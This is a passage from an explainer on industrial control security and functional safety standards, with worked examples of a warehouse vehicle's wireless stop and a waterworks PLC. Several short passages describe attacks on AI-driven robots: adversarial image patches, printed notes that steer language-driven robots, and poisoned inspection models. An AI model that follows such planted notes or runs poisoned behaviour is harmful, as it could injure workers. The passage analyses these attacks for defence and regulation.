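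The most serious drawback is delay to urgent repairs. If new tests take two weeks, a flaw as severe as the one in Universal Robots' software could go unrepaired for that long. CISA accepts that formal change management is usually slower than IT patching and wants owners to have a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The standard could allow an urgent repair before all the evidence is ready, as long as the owner reduces the possible harm. For example, the warehouse vehicle could run the repaired software at walking pace until it had passed its driving tests.

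### How existing plants could comply

Much of the equipment in use could not meet these requirements by itself. The European draft offers a precedent. For several requirements, it lets a component comply "directly or by supporting measures", which means that another device can provide the required function. CISA similarly recommends compensating controls for old equipment, such as separate monitoring, network segmentation and physical safeguards.

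For a waterworks with a 15-year-old PLC, compliance could look like this:

| Requirement | What the old PLC lacks | Supporting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software integrity | It can't check its own program | Staff compare the running program with a protected copy every week |
| Operating envelope | It accepts any set point | A small device on the network cable rejects values above 4.5 metres |
| Independent monitor | It has no second processor | The separately wired float switch shuts the second inlet valve, and staff time it every year |
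| Evidence after changes | It keeps few logs | Staff record each change and repeat the tests that it affects |

The device on the cable would not stop somebody who plugged a laptop directly into the PLC, so the owner would also need a locked cabinet. A weekly comparison could leave an altered program running for almost seven days. That may be acceptable for the tank because the float switch works regardless of the program, but not for a machine without an independent stop.

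Owners could start with the present configuration, test the most important limits and keep evidence from then on. They shouldn't have to reconstruct 15 years of missing records. CISA recommends using purchases to gradually replace insecure equipment, so a utility could write the fuller requirements into the order for its next PLC. If it replaces its controllers evenly over 15 years, only a fifth will be new after three years, and the supporting measures will have to protect the rest for much longer.

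Some plants will still have a hazard with no affordable supporting measure. The owner should then record an exception that names the possible loss, the person who accepted the risk and the date by which the equipment will be replaced or reviewed. Until then, the plant may have to run more slowly or keep an operator beside a manual shut-off whenever the equipment is running.

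## What do safety, robot and machinery rules add?

A manual shut-off beside a hazardous machine must also meet rules that safety engineers and lawmakers wrote outside OT security. These rules are based on the harm equipment can do to people, so they already require part of what behavioural assurance needs. Most of them do much less to protect against attackers.

### IEC 61508 and the reliability of protection

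IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Robot standards are generally based on it, according to Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. Engineers start from a hazard and define a safety function that prevents it. They then assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove.

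For a function needed no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed to below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, and so on down to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Suppose the float switch in the town's water tank breaks once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A broken switch then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the probability that it is out of order when the water reaches it is roughly 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is within the range for SIL 2. Monthly tests would reduce it to 1 in 2,400, within the range for SIL 3.

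The standard requires stricter development methods, as well as testing, for each higher level, because a programming error is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur.

The current edition dates from 2010. It recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but it isn't a security standard. Belliardi listed nearly every part as under revision for a third edition in May 2026.

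### Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera with no faults may still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They change the design to deal with the known hazards and run tests to look for unknown ones.

In Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, functional safety engineer Sunil Doddi describes a robot that became violently unstable because its programmers had told it to stay upright no matter what, without realising that this could be dangerous. Doddi takes the case from a viral video and doesn't name the robot, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

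ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, but its tests can also be used for security. In the simulations described earlier, a benign patch in the camera image made OpenVLA fail more often. A malicious patch can do the same, because the model receives only the image and no information about why the patch is there. A robot maker could therefore use the ISO method and add scenes that an attacker might arrange.

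Doddi considers fixed responses inadequate for robots in changing surroundings and recommends "adaptive" safety. The warehouse vehicle's stopping rule already adapts in one sense, because the required distance depends on speed, but engineers set the formula beforehand and can check it. If a neural network could generate a new stopping rule while the vehicle was moving, an attacker who influenced the network could also influence the rule.

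Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their installation. The 2025 edition incorporated the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and added cybersecurity requirements only where they affect robot safety. Theft of a robot's production data would therefore fall outside the standard. Hartmann and colleagues found that the new Part 1 excludes applications involving mobile platforms, although Semiconductor Engineering lists the standard as including autonomous mobile robots. The buyer of a wheeled robot with an arm should ask which standard the supplier applied to the base and which to the arm.

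### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The closest legal counterpart to behavioural assurance is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive.

The EU Machinery Regulation's requirements on "protection against corruption" cover both accidents and deliberate tampering. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not.

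Control systems must also, where the risks call for it, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither an operator nor the machine may change a setting in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. The warehouse vehicle would break this rule if a supervisor with a valid login could cut its stopping distance from 1.8 to 0.8 metres, even though an access policy would have allowed the change.

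Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" have additional duties:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe.

An outside body must assess machine learning with self-evolving behaviour if it performs a safety function, but the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning on the vehicle clearly qualifies, but one that the supplier retrains every week and installs as a fixed file may not, even though the vehicle's driving could change just as much. A manufacturer can avoid much of this doubt by having a simple, separate monitor perform the safety function, because the assessment covers only the parts that perform safety functions.

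The Regulation has two further weaknesses. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. The Regulation also requires the decision records solely so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance to an authority that asks for them. An owner who wants them for investigating an incident should secure access in the purchase contract.

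### The 2026 amendment and the Cyber Resilience Act

Until an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, machinery was on the list of products to which the EU's AI Act applies directly. It is now on a list of products whose AI requirements come mainly through their own sector's law. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and reporting serious incidents.

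The change was meant to remove overlaps while keeping a consistent level of protection, according to the text released by the Council of the EU (2026). DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, welcomed it. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion article, calls the move "so concerning" because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and can cause deaths when it fails.

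The worry is reasonable, but AI machinery will still have to meet the requirements on malicious interference and self-evolving behaviour from January 2027. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products won't apply until August 2028 either, so the sectoral route causes no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The amendment's effect will depend mainly on whether the Commission's version is as strict as the original.

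The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, from a PLC to a connected vehicle. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets requirements for their design, development and production, and for how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* describes the Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, as taking a product safety approach, which means that a manufacturer has to treat weak security much like a dangerous defect. The Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

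The warehouse vehicle would come under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation. The two laws overlap where tampering, such as changing the monitor's program, could hurt someone. Theft of the vehicle's route data concerns only the Cyber Resilience Act, while a badly placed stop button concerns only the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer can reuse evidence, but has to show that it satisfies both sets of requirements.

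The Council's text confirms that if a high-risk AI product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The Commission still has to write the corresponding rules for machinery.

### Why safety levels and security levels don't convert

The levels in IEC 61508 do not correspond to those in IEC 62443, although both standards number them from 1 to 4. An emergency stop illustrates the difference.

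Suppose each warehouse vehicle has a wireless stop button on a handset. The handset sends an "all clear" message ten times a second until someone presses the button, and the vehicle brakes if the messages stop arriving. A flat battery or broken radio therefore stops the vehicle instead of leaving it without a working stop button, which is what the Machinery Regulation requires of wireless control.

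Workers use the button more than once a year, so IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour. The limit is one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one per million at SIL 2. Suppose the dangerous failure rates are:

- handset: 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- receiver and logic: 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- power cut-off and brakes: 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The total is 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 2 million hours, which is within the range for SIL 2. Fifty vehicles running day and night would together have one about every four and a half years.

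Suppose somebody records the "all clear" messages and plays them back. A worker presses the button, but the vehicle keeps receiving valid messages and drives on. No component has failed, so the safety calculation stays the same. A second handset design adds a counter and a cryptographic code to each message, so the receiver rejects old ones. But this design uses a cheap relay that sticks closed once every 50,000 hours.

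| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random failures | One per 2 million hours | At least one per 50,000 hours |
| Safety integrity | Within the range for SIL 2 | Too unreliable for SIL 1 |
| Attacker with a radio recorder | Can keep the vehicle moving | Cannot do so with old messages |
| Security | Fails against a Level 2 attacker, who has simple means | Could be part of a Level 2 system |

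Converting a security level to a safety integrity level (SIL) would require knowing how often people attack. A security level describes only the attacker, so it doesn't give that rate. One successful attack a year on this fleet adds about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which lowers the first design to the SIL 1 range. One a week makes it too unreliable for any SIL.

A rule that every SIL 3 function needs Security Level 3 would also misdirect money. A mechanical relief valve has no software to protect, whatever its SIL, while a SIL 1 function reachable from the internet may need strong security. The SIL still helps a security team because it indicates that a failure could cause serious harm. The draft of IEC 62443-1-1 that Belliardi quotes calls for including cybersecurity in the hazard analysis and throughout the safety lifecycle, which connects safety and security better than converting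 SILs to Security Levels would.

### An urgent patch or renewed safety approval?

Suppose researchers publish a way to take over the stop button's receiver by radio. The supplier has a patch in three days, but the safety assessor needs six weeks to approve it.

The assessor's caution may be justified, because the patched receiver might take an extra 0.1 seconds to check each message. At 2.0 m/s, that would increase the vehicle's stopping distance from 1.6 to 1.8 metres, and the approved distance would be wrong. But the old approval is also flawed, since it assumed that nobody could take over the receiver.

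The owner can install the patch and reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s. Braking then covers 0.25 metres, and with the extra delay the vehicle stops within 0.65 metres. Even if the patch had added a full second of delay, the vehicle would stop within 1.55 metres, which is still less than the approved distance.

Driving slowly doesn't help if the patch makes the receiver ignore the button altogether. Staff could press the button ten times on each of the 50 vehicles before using them again. If all 500 stops succeed, and the vehicles have identical software and similar parts, the owner can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of presses will fail. This result falls far short of proving SIL 2, but it may be acceptable for six weeks at walking pace if each vehicle also has wired stop buttons on its body.

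Running the radio software and the stopping logic on separate processors would avoid most of this, because a radio patch would leave the approved logic unchanged and the assessor would have less to examine. The Cyber Resilience Act also helps, because it requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

The Machinery Regulation also allows for planned patches. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protection. A manufacturer can therefore describe in advance which parts a security update may change and which tests must follow. Owners who write their own patch can't rely on that plan, and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the patch is a substantial modification.

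### Strict authentication or emergency access?

The warehouse vehicle would travel another 16 metres if a worker had to spend eight seconds entering a password before stopping it. The Machinery Regulation requires controls that people can operate "without hesitation or loss of time", and gives stop controls priority over start controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one normally locks the others, but never their stop buttons.

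The solution is to authenticate the handset but not the person holding it. The receiver checks the cryptographic code on each message automatically, and anybody can press the button. Restarting the vehicle is less urgent, so it can require a worker's badge.

Emergencies that require someone to start equipment are harder. During a chlorine leak at the waterworks, an operator may need to close a valve and switch on the fans while the only person with the password is outside. The owner could install a panel under a sealed cover that lets the operator do only those two things, without a login. Breaking the seal would sound an alarm, and the panel would not be connected to the network. An intruder in the building could misuse it, but only to close the valve and run the fans.

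Emergency access also has to work when the authentication system is under attack. If every login depends on a central server, an attacker who disables the server locks out the staff. The intruder at the Polish heat and power plant used an access control against the plant's owners by setting passwords on the PLCs. A local key kept in the control room would give staff access without the server, but they also need a tested way to reset a locked PLC.

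### A shared framework for safety and security

IEC 63069 is meant to settle such conflicts before they reach the plant floor. A 2019 technical report under that number set out three principles: security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures shouldn't weaken security, and the two sets of measures should be compatible. For the wireless button, safety engineers would specify that the stop must begin within 0.3 seconds, and security engineers would choose a message check that fits within this limit.

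Belliardi lists a new version as a technical specification in progress and remarks that the work "is a challenge by itself". A framework can require the two teams to resolve their conflicts during design and record the result, but the owner still has to decide whether a patch is worth six weeks of slow deliveries.

The 2019 report also bases the evaluation of safety functions on the assumption that security measures work. This lets safety engineers calculate failure rates without guessing how often people will attack, but those rates may not hold after a successful intrusion. An owner who wants protection after an intrusion needs a safety function that the intruder can't reach, such as a wired stop.

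### Standards for AI and industrial agents

The main project on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC 22440, which will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. All three were still in progress in May 2026, according to Belliardi. Until they are published, engineers can use ISO/IEC TR 5469, an earlier technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. A related project, ISO/IEC 25223, concerns how to measure uncertainty in an AI system's output.

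IEC 63718, on industrial agents and multi-agent systems, is at an earlier stage. Belliardi lists five initial parts, on fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance indicators. The first was a project in progress and the others were in preparation. None has security or safety in its title, though he wants both considered from the start.

His lists support his judgement that security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing lag behind the safety work. They include a joint group on AI and functional safety with 64 seats, but no equivalent group on AI and security. None of the IEC 62443 parts he lists mentions AI in its title. Titles are weak evidence, because a revised part could still contain AI requirements. His lists also centre on his own committee's work. CISA's guidance on AI in OT helps fill the gap, but it is voluntary.

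The safety field is also only modestly ahead. Johnston notes in Semiconductor Engineering that some standards explicitly exclude AI from high-integrity functions. Adam White of the chipmaker Infineon says the industry is still working out which parts of a humanoid robot need functional safety.

Keeping AI out of a safety function is a good defence, because an attacker who poisons the driving network still can't disable a stop that doesn't depend on it. The lag in security standards matters most where a neural network is the safeguard, such as a camera model that has to recognise people. The owner then needs requirements that cover poisoned data and misleading images as well as random failures, and Belliardi is right to call these requirements urgent.

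### What remains uncovered when the cause is deliberate

The two European laws cover many attacks between them, but leave gaps that depend on who gets hurt and how unusual the attack is:

| Deliberate act | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the stop button's "all clear" messages | Covered, since the attack is foreseeable and could injure someone | Covered as a weakness in the product |
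| Halting all 50 vehicles in open aisles | Mostly outside, unless the stop endangers people | Covered, since manufacturers must protect essential functions from disruption |
| Leaving a note that sends hypochlorite to the acid rack | Covered only if such a note is reasonably foreseeable | Unclear, because the robot reads the note correctly through its normal camera |
| Poisoning a model so that it passes cracked brackets | Mostly outside, because the inspection robot itself injures nobody | Unclear if the tampering happened before the manufacturer signed the model |

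Much depends on which attacks count as "foreseeable". The manufacturer judges this first, in its risk assessment, and has a commercial reason to consider unusual attacks unlikely. Published experiments should make that judgement harder to defend. After Samarakoon and colleagues' trials with printed notes, a maker of language-driven robots could hardly claim that nobody had thought of this method.

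Neither law sets limits for the owner's process, so an authorised engineer can still overflow the town's tank by entering a set point of 6 metres. The laws also do not apply to most equipment already in use. If the warehouse owner buys 50 vehicles that enter the market in December 2026, those vehicles may run for 15 years without having to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement on malicious interference, unless somebody substantially modifies them.
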